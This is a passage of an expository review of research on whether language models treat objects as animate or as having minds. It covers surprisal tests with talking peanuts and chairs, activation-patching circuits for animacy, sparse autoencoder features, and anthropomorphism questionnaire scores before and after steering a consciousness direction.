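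Yet the method largely worked. Endings like "salted" were closer than endings like "in love" to the preceding words in the last sentence, but endings like "in love" were closer when the whole story was included. Both differences were significant for two of the three sets of vectors, and the third showed a weaker shift in the same direction.

The six language models did no better overall. Given only the last sentence, all six assigned lower probability to endings like "in love" than to endings like "salted". Given the full story, two GPT-2 models assigned significantly higher probability to endings like "in love", consistent with people, who found those endings less surprising. In the other four models, the difference disappeared but did not reverse.

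Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the N400 result is weaker evidence for a mental picture of the peanut in listeners' minds than researchers had thought, though the students' own reports still suggest that they formed one. The argument does more to weaken the claim that language models form such a picture, because we can't rely on a model's reports in the same way. A model may well keep track of who is singing, since it takes word order into account, but it could have passed this test without doing so.

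### One verb of context

Hanna and colleagues tried to reduce the help that models could get from the story by replacing it with a single verb. They combined 181 nouns for objects, 191 verbs that normally need a living subject and four sentence patterns to make 10,000 unfinished sentences. Their example is "The chair spoke and began to". (A chair that speaks may be the person running a meeting, but "The telephone sighed and began to" doesn't have this problem.)

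For each sentence they compared three probability distributions over the next token:

- O, after "The chair spoke and began to"
- I, after "The chair began to"
- A, after a sentence about a person, such as "The woman began to"

They measured how far apart two distributions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the woman and the speaking chair, it is

D(A‖O) = Σ A(w) × log₂(A(w) / O(w))

where the sum is over every possible next token w. The logarithm is equal to the token's surprisal after the speaking chair minus its surprisal after the woman. The divergence is therefore the average extra surprisal, in bits, when words that follow the woman turn up after the speaking chair instead. It is zero if the model makes exactly the same predictions for both.

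Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that only three words could come next:

| Next word | A: the woman | I: the chair | O: the chair that spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| laugh | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| creak | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Then

D(A‖I) = 0.5 log₂ 5 + 0.4 log₂ 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.93

D(A‖O) = 0.5 log₂(5/3) + 0.4 log₂ 1 + 0.1 log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.21

Adding "spoke and" moves the predictions most of the way towards those for the woman, though "laugh" and "creak" are still equally likely.

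In all ten models, adding the verb reduced the average divergence from the sentence about a person. In the OPT models, and more weakly in the LLaMA models, predictions for the speaking chair were closer to those for the person than to those for the same chair without the verb.

The results vary a lot around the averages. The table gives some of the most likely next words for six of the sentences, two of which Hanna and colleagues published on a poster about the study.

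| Sentence | Some of the likeliest next words |
|---|---|
| The kilt commented and started to | walk, move, laugh |
| The cart noticed and was very | angry, excited, interested |
| The firewood replied and was very | helpful, happy, friendly |
| The dime retired and was very | rare, valuable, popular |
| The road gulped and became very | narrow, dark, wide |
| The telephone sighed and began to | ring, speak, be |

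The predictions for the first three objects would suit a person, but those for the dime, the road and the telephone were mostly typical of such objects, as if the verb had made no difference.

To explain the shifts in predictions, the researchers examined the results of one LLaMA model, since the others behaved similarly. Verbs for mental or social acts, such as "apologise", shifted the predictions further towards a person's than physical verbs such as "cough" did. Predictions also shifted more when the sentence called for another verb than when it called for an adjective. The shift did not clearly depend on how animate or concrete people had rated the noun. However, the researchers had deliberately picked nouns with low animacy ratings, so the ratings may have varied too little to show an effect.

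They also considered whether a model might ignore the chair, because "spoke and began to" is usually about a person. To make the chair harder to ignore, they changed the sentence to "After it spoke, the chair began to", which ends with the same four words as the sentence about an ordinary chair. The predictions still moved towards those for the person, but by less. No model's predictions were now closer to those for the person than to those for the ordinary chair.

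The smaller shift suggests that the original wording contributed to the effect. The new wording isn't a perfect control, because "it" is an unusual pronoun for a character and could refer to something other than the chair. By contrast, the English translation of the Dutch story uses "he" for the peanut, which strongly hints that the peanut is a character.

### Asking models how surprised they are

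Calculating surprisal requires a model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for commercial models. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto, 2024) instead asked seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to rate their surprise at each story from 0 to 30.

The ratings changed in much the same way as surprisal. In one story, an old woman at the market talks about recipes with either a confectioner or an apple pie. The models at first gave higher ratings to stories with an object, like the pie, than to those with a person, but the difference shrank as the stories went on. It was still significant in most models at the third measurement, and only the largest showed no significant difference by the fifth.

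A rating of this kind may not reflect the probability the model assigned to the words. GPT-4 was presumably trained on enough text to predict that people would find a talking apple pie surprising, and could give a sensible rating on that basis alone. The models also rated whole passages, so a rating can't be traced to one word.

The second test, which resembled the one with the diamond, is harder to interpret. A sandwich hears of an imminent attack and starts calling everyone he knows, and the model rates a last sentence in which he is either "worried" or "delicious". Ranaldi and colleagues write that the story reduced surprise more for adjectives like "delicious" than for ones like "worried", and that this agrees with the human experiments. Given the peanut result, we would expect the opposite, so either the wording is a slip or the models didn't behave as people do. In the sample prompt,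 the last sentence also goes on to describe the sandwich's concern for his loved ones, which identifies him as a character even when the adjective is "delicious".

*Beyond Binary Animacy* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2025) provides direct evidence that ratings or choices can disagree with probabilities. The study used both kinds of measure to examine how animacy affects grammar. English speakers can say "the boy that the woman is lifting" or use the passive, "the boy who's being lifted by the woman". They strongly prefer the passive when a person is being lifted, but the preference is weaker for an object such as a box.

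The researchers varied the animacy of both the lifter and the thing lifted. They asked people about pictures of these scenes, and separately counted clauses of this type in a sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. The table shows how often the passive appeared in people's answers and in the web text, with one example scene for each combination. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

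| Thing lifted | Lifter | Passives from people | Passives in the web sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Woman | 96% | 1 of 5 |
| Box | Woman | 63% | 14 of 71 |
| Boy | Balloons | 95% | 1 of 2 |
| Box | Balloons | 82% | 15 of 29 |

Only five people took part, with twenty answers each, but larger studies had already found the contrast between the first two rows.

Each model received a short story and two versions of an answer, and the version with the lower average surprisal per token counted as its choice. DistilGPT-2, a very small model, matched the human pattern closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across the four rows. GPT-Neo, which is much larger, had a correlation of −0.66 because it used the passive most often for boxes lifted by women, where people used it least. BERT-base chose the passive almost everywhere. The models clearly differed, although a correlation over four averages can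 easily be high or low by chance.

The results changed when the researchers asked the models to pick the more natural answer by typing "1" or "2". DistilGPT-2's choices explained only about 12% of the variation in people's choices, whereas its surprisal had explained 96%. DistilGPT-2 is a base model, so it may not have treated the prompt as a question. GPT-4o-mini's choices were closest to people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the active version nearly every time and explained that it sounded more direct and natural. Style guides also recommend the active voice, so its answers may reflect what it has learned about good writing more than what it would write unprompted.

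Li and colleagues argue that the better models have learned something about animacy beyond the statistics of their training data, because the web sample didn't predict the models' preferences or people's. The sample is too small to support this. Only two of its roughly 107 relevant clauses describe an object acting on a person or animal. Even a much larger count of this one construction wouldn't cover everything a model could learn from. A model might learn from simple sentences that people tend to be subjects, and then prefer clauses that make a person the subject.

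### From a talking chair to a chair with a perspective

Suppose a model is given "The chair spoke and began to" and assigns "laugh" a high probability. There are simpler explanations for this than that the model treats the chair as having a perspective.

One explanation is that the model has learned which verbs tend to occur together. Things that speak in English text are nearly always people, and people who have just spoken often laugh or cry. A model could use this pattern without attributing a perspective to the chair. The stronger effect of verbs like "apologise" fits this explanation too, because "apologise" is used almost only of people, whereas "cough" is also used of engines.

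Another possible explanation is that the model is responding to genre. A singing peanut suggests a children's story, where almost anything can fall in love. The model might then raise the probability of "in love" for every object mentioned, including the plate under the peanut.

Even if the model treats this peanut as alive, it may not treat him as having a perspective. Predicting "angry" or "in love" is better evidence of a perspective than predicting "walk" because those emotions imply that the character feels something, at least in the story. But a model could predict that the peanut is in love without tracking what he has seen or heard.

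A large effect of framing wouldn't mean that the model over-attributes minds to objects either, the way people do when they see feelings in moving triangles. The students who accepted the peanut in love had followed the story correctly, and presumably their beliefs about real peanuts didn't change. A model that kept predicting "salted" would be failing to follow the story.

Simple changes to the stories would help separate these explanations. To test for word association, researchers could write a version in which a man dances, smiles and sings about a girl while he eats a peanut. The words would be nearly the same, but a model that tracks who is singing should now give "the peanut was salted" a higher probability than "the peanut was in love". To test for genre, they could add an ordinary bowl to the original story. If "the bowl was in love" becomes nearly as probable as "the peanut was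 in love", the model is probably just responding to a kind of story in which objects have feelings. A smaller rise for the bowl would be reasonable, because a story with one singing object is more likely to contain another.

The clauses about lifting could provide a measure that depends less on vocabulary, though it would still test only animacy. After a story about a peanut who talks, a model that treats him as a person should become more likely to write "the peanut who's being lifted by the woman" than "the peanut that the woman is lifting". Words like "smile" and "crazy" give a model little reason to prefer either version.

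A test for perspective could use the false-belief story but replace Sean with the chair as the character who later looks for the book. Describing what the chair thinks wouldn't be odd if it has been speaking since the first line. The chair could watch Sean put the book in the box, then either stay awake or fall asleep while Anna moves the book to the basket. The two versions would have the same genre and almost the same verbs, so neither genre nor verbs would give the model much reason to predict that the chair will look in different places. A model that tracks what the chair has seen should favour "box" only if the chair slept.

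Replacing the chair with a person in the same story would show whether the model can do the task at all. Adding a talking lamp that stays awake throughout would show whether the model extends the chair's mistake to the lamp, as OLMo 2 did with David and Marta.

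## Where models compute animacy

After a chair speaks in a text, language models give more probability to words that would suit a person. Hanna and colleagues showed this from the models' output, but researchers can't tell from output alone which parts of a model produce the change, or whether any part is responsible for animacy. To find that out, they have to interfere with a model while it runs.

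*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, by Samuele Punzo, Giovanni Cinà and Sandro Pezzelle, searches for an animacy circuit in four publicly downloadable models: GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that causally produces a particular behaviour. All four models are small by current standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

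### Sentences that call for a person or a thing

The models had to continue a sentence. After "The victim was examined by the", most readers expect a person, perhaps a doctor. After "The victim was blinded by the", they are more likely to expect something like an explosion. The two sentences differ only in the verb, so any difference in a model's predictions must come from the verb.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 propose ten sets of vocabulary on subjects such as vehicles, cooking and the law. Each set had 20 nouns like "victim", 10 verbs that call for a person and 10 that call for a thing or event. Combining them within each set gives 10 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 pairs of sentences. The researchers kept the 9,532 pairs that another model rated as plausible and whose nouns and verbs were single tokens in all four models.

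No single word is the right continuation, so the test compared two lists of nouns, each with 401 to 450 words depending on the model. One list had only words for people, such as "farmer" and "detective". The other had words for objects, substances, events and the like. Long lists limit the influence of any one word, which matters because a sentence can favour some words for people over others. For instance, "The ship was maneuvered by the" favours "captain" over "lawyer".

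A model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The measure was

m = mean logit(person nouns) − mean logit(thing nouns)

so a positive m means that the model leans towards people. The conversion to probabilities shifts the logarithm of every word's probability by the same amount, so m is also a difference in surprisal:

m ≈ 0.69 × (mean surprisal(thing nouns) − mean surprisal(person nouns))

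The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and only changes the units. These averages weight unlikely and likely nouns equally, so m describes how a large part of the vocabulary leans rather than what the model would write.

A model passed a pair if m was positive for the verb that calls for a person and negative for the other verb. A model with random signs would pass 25% of the pairs. GPT-2 and Llama passed almost 50%, Gemma 46% and Qwen 45%.

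These scores are well above chance, but every model failed at least half the pairs. Some failures may be due to flaws in the test. "The appeal was blocked by the" is meant to be followed by a thing, but judges block appeals too. In all four models, the values of m for this prompt and "The appeal was reviewed by the" differed by less than 0.2. For "The tree was planted by the" and "The tree was choked by the", the values differed by 3.3 to 5.2. A difference of 3.5 means that changing "choked" to "planted" makes a typical person noun about 33 times more probable relative to a typical thing noun.

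A model could also respond to the verb correctly and still fail. If m were 1.5 after "examined" and 0.3 after "blinded", the verb would have shifted m in the right direction, but the model would have favoured people both times.

### Copying activations from one sentence to the other

For each model, the researchers searched for a circuit using 500 of the clearer pairs the model had passed. They tested the circuit on the other pairs it had passed.

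They treated the model as a network of components, mainly attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), joined by connections. An MLP transforms each word's vector separately. In activation patching, a researcher tests whether a connection matters by running the model on both sentences, copying what the connection carried in one run into the other, and checking how much m changes.

Patching connections one at a time would be slow, because Qwen alone has nearly 700,000 of them by the researchers' way of counting. They therefore estimated each connection's importance:

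importance ≈ (change in what the connection carries) · (sensitivity of m to that change)

Software can compute the sensitivities for all the connections at once. The researchers averaged each sensitivity over several steps between the two sentences, since a connection can seem unimportant at one step but matter at another. They then built circuits of increasing size, starting with the most important connections, and chose the smallest that was faithful enough.

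Faithfulness measures how much of the difference between the two sentences a circuit can reproduce:

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_blinded) / (m_examined − m_blinded)

Here m_patched is the score for "The victim was blinded by the" after the researchers copy in the values the circuit's connections carried for "The victim was examined by the".

To take some invented numbers, suppose that m is 1.2 for the sentence with "examined" and −0.8 for the one with "blinded", and that patching the circuit raises the second score to 0.9. Then

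faithfulness = (0.9 − (−0.8)) / (1.2 − (−0.8)) = 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85

The circuit reproduced 85% of the difference, the average the researchers required. A score of 0 means the circuit has no effect, and 1 means it reproduces the whole difference. The score can exceed 1 if patching pushes m past its value for "examined".

### A large circuit with a small core

The search found a sufficiently faithful circuit in every model. The table gives each circuit's size and faithfulness, and the results of cutting connections from the full model. The researchers cut a connection by replacing its value with the value it would have had for the other sentence.

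| Model | Connections in the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness after cutting the top 20 connections | After cutting the most damaging other set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1,342 | 86% | 1% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92% | 3% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 88% | 6% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 86% | 2% | 58% |

Qwen needed only 1.74% of its connections, while the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Qwen has so many connections in total that its circuit still has about nine times as many as GPT-2's.

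Random sets of connections of the same size reproduced almost none of the difference. When the researchers repeated the search with other samples of 500 pairs, they found mostly the same connections, so the circuits don't seem to depend on the particular sample. They are also larger and more spread out than circuits other researchers have found for tasks such as comparing two numbers or naming a country's capital. Punzo and colleagues think this is because animacy depends on several things, including what words mean and who or what usually causes an event.

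Cutting just 20 connections nearly eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also removed these connections and searched again for a backup circuit, but none they found was more than 6% faithful.

This core may be less specific to animacy than it appears. One of its most important connections carries the input to the first MLP. The two sentences differ only in the verb, which enters the model by this route, so cutting it would disrupt anything that depends on the verb. The researchers compared the core with other sets of connections, but they didn't test it on a choice that depends on the verb but not on animacy. For example, "The man was examined by the" calls for a doctor and "The man was sued by the" might call for a tenant, and both are people. If cutting the same 20 connections ruined that choice too, the core would just be carrying information about the verb.

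### From the verb to the next word

The vectors for the two kinds of verb differ before the model processes the sentence. The researchers plotted the verbs' vectors as they entered the first layer, using the two directions along which the vectors varied most. In all four models, the verbs that call for a person were clearly separate from those that call for a thing. At that point a verb's vector contains nothing from the surrounding words, so the model's stored vector for "examined" apparently includes information about who does the examining.

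The first MLP was the most important component in GPT-2 by a wide margin, and it was at or near the top in the other models. But it had little direct effect on the nouns' logits, and most of the direct effect came from later MLPs. The researchers infer that the first MLP prepares information about the verb, and later layers turn that information into a preference for people or things.

In between, the information has to get from the verb to the final "the", where the model makes its prediction, and only attention heads can move information from one word to another. The route is clearest in Llama, where early heads at "by" attend strongly to the verb and a much later head at "the" attends mainly to "by". Gemma has part of this route, and the researchers couldn't find one in Qwen. In every model, the heads attended to nearly the same places whichever verb the sentence contained, so the difference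 must lie mainly in what information they moved.

The researchers call this account preliminary because they haven't identified what the components represent. Vivian Li's animacy direction showed that GPT-2's activations contain information about the animacy of nouns. The patching adds to this by showing that models use some of the information they have about verbs.

### New sentences and proper names

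If a circuit handles animacy in general, it should still work when the sentences or the possible answers change. The researchers tested this with new sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical tests, such as "Amanda was respected by some". They also replaced the two lists of nouns, one with people's names and the other with names of places, organisations, products and works. The table gives the accuracy of each original circuit, with the full model's accuracy in brackets.

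| Model | New sentences, original nouns | Original sentences, names | New sentences, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The full models score 100% in the middle column because the researchers kept only the pairs those models passed. With one change, most circuits still worked fairly well. With both changes, the circuits did badly while the full models did well. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture only part of how the models handle animacy and that the rest happens elsewhere in the models.

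The scores on new sentences are hard to interpret because every BLiMP sentence requires a person. A circuit could get them all right just by always favouring people, or all wrong by always favouring things. GPT-2's scores of 95% and 5% could therefore reflect a constant bias that reverses when names replace nouns. Including sentences that require a thing would have settled this.

Qwen's circuit scored only 33% on the new sentences even with the original nouns. The researchers suggest that it may be more sensitive to such changes because it is much smaller than the others. I doubt this, because only Llama's circuit has more connections.

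The researchers also searched for new circuits using the original sentences with names. These circuits overlapped with the old ones, most clearly in Gemma, where 4,041 of 4,992 connections were the same. In Llama, the new circuit had only 1,358 connections, 1,272 of which were in the old one. So the models seem to reuse part of a mechanism when the answers change from "farmer" to a person's name.

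Some grammatical patterns have more general mechanisms. In "Which box did the woman lift?", for instance, the reader has to connect "which box" with the empty place after "lift". Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that models handle different constructions of this type with a shared, localised mechanism. Perhaps animacy is harder to localise because a sentence often has no visible sign of it.

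### Attention heads that carry animacy to the grammar

The sentences about the victim test what a model expects of a noun that hasn't appeared yet. Testing how it treats an object it has already read about requires a different task. Yue Li, Yan Cong and Elaine Francis had such a task from their 2025 study, which examined how animacy affects the choice between active and passive clauses about a woman lifting a boy or a box.

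*Mechanistic Interpretability of Animacy Effects on Structure Choice in GPT-2* (2026) looks for the source of the effect inside GPT-2 Small. Punzo and colleagues report that the study identified attention heads that carry some of the effect.

Attention heads accounted for a much smaller share of the importance in the animacy circuits than MLPs did. This is consistent with the study of GPT-2's heads, because a head can carry the information that a box is inanimate to the place where the model uses it, while MLPs do most of the computation before and after.

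Heads can also look more important than they are. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 whose attention seems to link verbs to their subjects. It reports that redirecting all four to a distracting noun weakened but did not eliminate the model's preference for continuations that suited the true subject. The evidence that these heads mattered more than random ones was limited and conflicting. Li, Cong and Francis did more than observe where heads attend; they linked theirs to an effect on the model's choices. Animacy may still affect those choices by other routes.

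This task is useful for studying objects because the box appears in the sentence. A difference between "boy" and "box" may still have nothing to do with perspective, since a boy is also alive and can act.

### Features for animals and passives

A circuit identifies the connections that matter without showing what information they carry. To study that, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. It is an extra network that learns to approximate an activation vector x as a sum of features:

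x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction in the activations, and each f is that feature's current strength. The autoencoder has many more features than x has numbers, but it is typically limited to using a few dozen at once. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without this limit, the autoencoder could assign one feature to each dimension of x, leave the rest at zero, and reproduce x perfectly without revealing anything about it.

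A feature for animacy should be active for farmers and foxes but not for forks, and changing its strength should change the model's predictions accordingly. Researchers don't seem to have published a study of such a feature, or of one for agency. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, does list a feature in GPT-2 Small labelled "mentions of animals or references related to animals", and another with a label about passive constructions.

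Both are weak evidence because a language model wrote the labels, and a second model described the animal feature slightly differently, as responding particularly to "animal-related topics or initiatives". If that description is better, the feature would represent a topic rather than animacy, and it might be active for a leaflet about a kennel but not for a farmer.

Labels of this kind usually come from showing a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example where four features were active for the word "growing". Two captured that it was the "-ing" form of "grow", and together the four seemed to capture its role in the text. But usually more features are active, including some that are hard to interpret.

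Agency raises another difficulty because it depends on a word's role as well as its meaning. The actor is the agent in "the actor saw the dog" but not in "the dog saw the actor". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders recover features that pair a word with its position in a sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. As the researchers expected, autoencoders trained without the right answers recovered these features less well than those trained with them. The researchers note that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders is still disputed.

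Even a well-tested animacy feature would not show what a model represents about a particular chair. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes features that stand for concepts from ones that may stand for whole propositions, or even for attitudes such as goals. A model could have a feature for the concept "inanimate", active whenever the text is about furniture, and never represent the proposition "the chair can't see the car outside". Researchers have also looked for directions connected with attributing minds, which would be more relevant to perspective than a feature for animals.

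### A person, a storm and a camera

The circuit study is still the best internal evidence on animacy, but all its animate nouns refer to people, because Punzo and colleagues wanted to compare intentional agents with inanimate causes. They say they haven't shown that the same computation handles animals or personified objects. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) has a broader set of sentences, covering humans, imaginary beings, animals, plants and inanimate things, but it lacks the matched pairs that patching requires.

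The circuits also come only from pairs that the models passed, so they can't explain the failures. The ten sets of vocabulary contain at most 100 verbs of each type, many of which must appear in both the search and the test. A circuit might work well partly because of information specific to those verbs. The researchers recommend testing with vocabulary not used in the search.

Within those limits, there is good evidence that the models use a verb to predict whether a person or a thing caused an event, and that they do so through connections that researchers can find and cut. This is evidence about agents, though many of the verbs also imply a point of view, since someone who examines or inspects a thing presumably sees it and forms a judgement. But a person also differs from a storm in being alive and having goals, so the connections may be responding to those differences instead.

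A camera would be a better test than a storm. "Guard" and "camera" can both follow "The corridor was filmed by the", but "flood" can't. Researchers could patch activations from that sentence into "The corridor was damaged by the" and measure the logits of the three words separately. If the animacy circuit raised "guard" but not "camera", it would probably be specific to people. If it raised both, it would be closer to representing what can take in information, or perhaps just what people film with. The test would therefore also need verbs like "scanned" and "detected".

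The study also doesn't show how the models classify the object mentioned first. Someone could put a chair in the victim's place and compare "The chair was inspected by the" with "The chair was crushed by the". The circuit would respond to the change of verb, but the chair would be the same in both sentences and would have no point of view in either. To learn about the chair, researchers would have to keep the verb the same and change the chair, for example by having it talk in one version of a story and stand silently in the other. Both versions could end with "The letter was written by the". Researchers could then measure whether "chair" is more probable when the chair has talked, and whether any increase depends on the same connections that lead the model to expect a person after "examined".

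## Attributing minds to things: questionnaires and internal directions

The animacy circuits influence which words a model predicts next. Researchers can also ask a model directly how much of a mind an object has and compare its answer with people's. The answer may not reflect how the model treats an object in a story, but it provides a score for things like televisions and oceans, and researchers can look for directions in the model's activations that change the score.

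### The anthropomorphism questionnaire

Psychologists often measure anthropomorphism with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published in 2010. People answer questions such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). The table lists the 15 questions from the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), arranged by property and kind of thing.

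| To what extent does it have... | Technology | Nature | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| intentions? | Technology in general | The wind | Cows |
| free will? | A car | The average mountain | The average fish |
| emotions? | A television set | The environment | A cheetah |
| consciousness? | The average robot | The ocean | The average reptile |
| a mind of its own? | The average computer | A tree | The average insect |

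Each thing appears in only one question, so the answers can't show whether people attribute more mind to a robot than to a television. The robot might score higher because it seems more like a person, or because its question is about consciousness and the television's is about emotion, which may be harder to attribute. The averages for technology, nature and animals are comparable because each group covers the same five properties, but they give no information about particular objects. The questionnaire has no question about a chair, and it puts a tree, which is alive, in the same group as a mountain.

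The questions about consciousness come closest to perspective in Nagel's sense, and those about intentions and free will are closer to agency. None of the questions is about seeing or knowing, so a camera and a brick could both score 0, even though the camera records what is in front of it.

Some people give high numbers to almost any question, which could make them look like strong anthropomorphisers. The IDAQ therefore has 15 companion questions about whether things are good-looking, active, useful, lethargic or durable. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* gives the example "to what extent is the average camera lethargic?" and says these questions measure people's general tendency to attribute properties to things. The companion questions are less reliable than the main ones. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent answers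 within a set of questions, they scored 0.58 and the main ones 0.80.

The IDAQ may also miss people's more spontaneous reactions. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* points out that the IDAQ requires abstract thinking about whether objects have minds. Another questionnaire asks instead whether people sometimes feel that their computer or printer is being awkward on purpose. Someone could often feel this and still give computers a 0 on the IDAQ. Similarly, *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports that most indirect signs of people seeing a mind in a robot don't match what they say when asked.

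A model's answers could diverge in the same way. The model might deny that televisions have emotions, then predict "angry" for a television in a story. A newer questionnaire might be better suited to testing this. In *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, David, Stowe and colleagues (2025) ask people to rate six simple statements about one specific object, which could be the television in the story.

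### Experience and agency

An average IDAQ score treats mind as something that a thing has more or less of. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested whether people think of minds this way. They collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, among them a baby, an adult man, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered a single question, such as which character is more able to feel pain, and asked it about every possible pair of characters:

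13 × 12 / 2 = 78 comparisons

The questions covered 18 mental capacities. The researchers calculated each character's average on each capacity and looked for groups of capacities whose averages rose and fell together. They found two groups, experience and agency. Experience had 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness. Agency had seven, including self-control, planning, memory and thought.

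Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, so a single scale from less mind to more would have captured most of the differences between characters. The second dimension is needed to describe unusual characters such as God, in whom people saw a lot of agency but little experience.

The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgments. If two characters had both caused someone's death, people thought the one with more agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). When people imagined having to harm one of two characters, they found it more painful to harm the one with more experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency).

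Studies have found one, two or three dimensions, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025). Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, call the two-part conclusion premature. Comparing a dog with God may show how people tell beings apart without showing how they divide up mental life. Some later analyses have found three groups of capacities: bodily needs such as hunger, emotions such as guilt and pride, and abilities to detect and use information, such as hearing and memory. The last group is the closest to access to information, and neither experience nor agency separates it from other capacities.

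People attribute some mind to machines, usually more agency than experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a study of eight real AI systems. The Roomba vacuum cleaner got the lowest score for experience, and Beam, a screen on wheels for video calls, got the lowest for agency. Sophia and Atlas, two humanlike robots, got the highest scores, but people rated all eight systems as having less agency than a frog. In another study, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading only three of its answers.

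### Three models and 500 Americans

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave the IDAQ to three small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Waytz, one of the researchers, helped create the questionnaire. The team added three questions about chatbots and three about humans, and asked each model every question 100 times. The models reasoned in writing before giving a number.

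For comparison, the researchers used a survey of 500 US residents from May and June 2023, which included the questions about chatbots but not those about humans. The table gives the average answers. The interval is the range that probably contains the average for US adults.

| Kind of thing | People | 95% interval | Models' average | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
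| Technology | 1.86 | 1.68–2.04 | 1.88 | 4.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Natural entities | 2.36 | 2.12–2.61 | 2.26 | 5.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.34–2.79 | 2.41 | 5.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 6.03–6.48 | 4.04 | 6.23 | 3.02 | 2.92 |
| Humans | – | – | 7.00 | 6.91 | 6.64 | 7.72 |

The models' average is very close to people's for technology, natural entities and chatbots. Only the score for animals falls outside the human interval. The averages therefore support a claim of under-attribution only for animals, although Kim and colleagues write in their discussion that the models systematically under-attribute minds to all four categories.

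Averaging also explains the close match for technology, since none of the three models' scores was near people's 1.86. Llama's score was more than twice as high, while Gemma-2-9B answered 0 almost every time. The low average for animals comes entirely from the two Gemma models, because Llama's score was nearly identical to people's.

Taken literally, Llama's answers suggest that it over-attributes minds to objects, but it may simply prefer numbers between about 5 and 7, where all of its averages fall. It rated animals only half a point above natural entities, whereas people rated them almost four points above. A 5 for a car doesn't have to mean that the model thinks the car partly has a mind. The models gave even humans only about 7 out of 10 for having minds, intentions and emotions, which would be a strange belief if the ratings were literal.

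The order of the scores is easier to interpret. All three models scored humans highest, animals second and everything else lower. For the Gemma models, the gap between animals and objects was more than two points, and the gap between humans and objects was much larger. These models distinguish between things with minds and things without, at least when asked.

Weakening the influence of the models' safety training raised the average scores for everything except humans, for whom the change was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that training affects how a tuned model answers questions about objects. But Kim and colleagues don't report questionnaire scores for the corresponding base models, so the result doesn't show how the models would have answered before any instruction tuning.

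### Adding a consciousness direction

The researchers suspected that the scores depended partly on how the models described themselves. To test this, they looked for a direction in the activations along which a model becomes more likely to call itself conscious. They used 3,096 short texts and set aside about a fifth for testing. In some of the texts, an AI says there is something it is like for it to think through a problem, and in others it says it is a language model and has no subjective experiences. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the denying texts from those for the affirming ones, as Li had done with words for objects and animals, and scaled the result to a length of 1.

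To steer a model, they added a multiple of this direction, v, to its activations x at one layer while it answered:

x′ = x + c v

The number c sets the strength. The researchers only considered settings that raised the scores for the model's descriptions of its own mind by 2 to 7 points on the 10-point scale, and they favoured larger effects. They therefore selected for large changes in what the models said about themselves, but not for changes in what the models said about cars and mountains.

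| Kind of thing | Before steering | After steering | People | Steered models minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 | +4.96 |
| Natural entities | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 | +4.63 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 | +4.38 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 | +1.29 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – | – |

Before steering, the models rated humans 5.12 points above technology. After steering, the difference was 0.29 points. In Gemma-2-2B the order reversed, with technology at 7.14 and humans at 6.79.

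### Mind attribution or general agreement?

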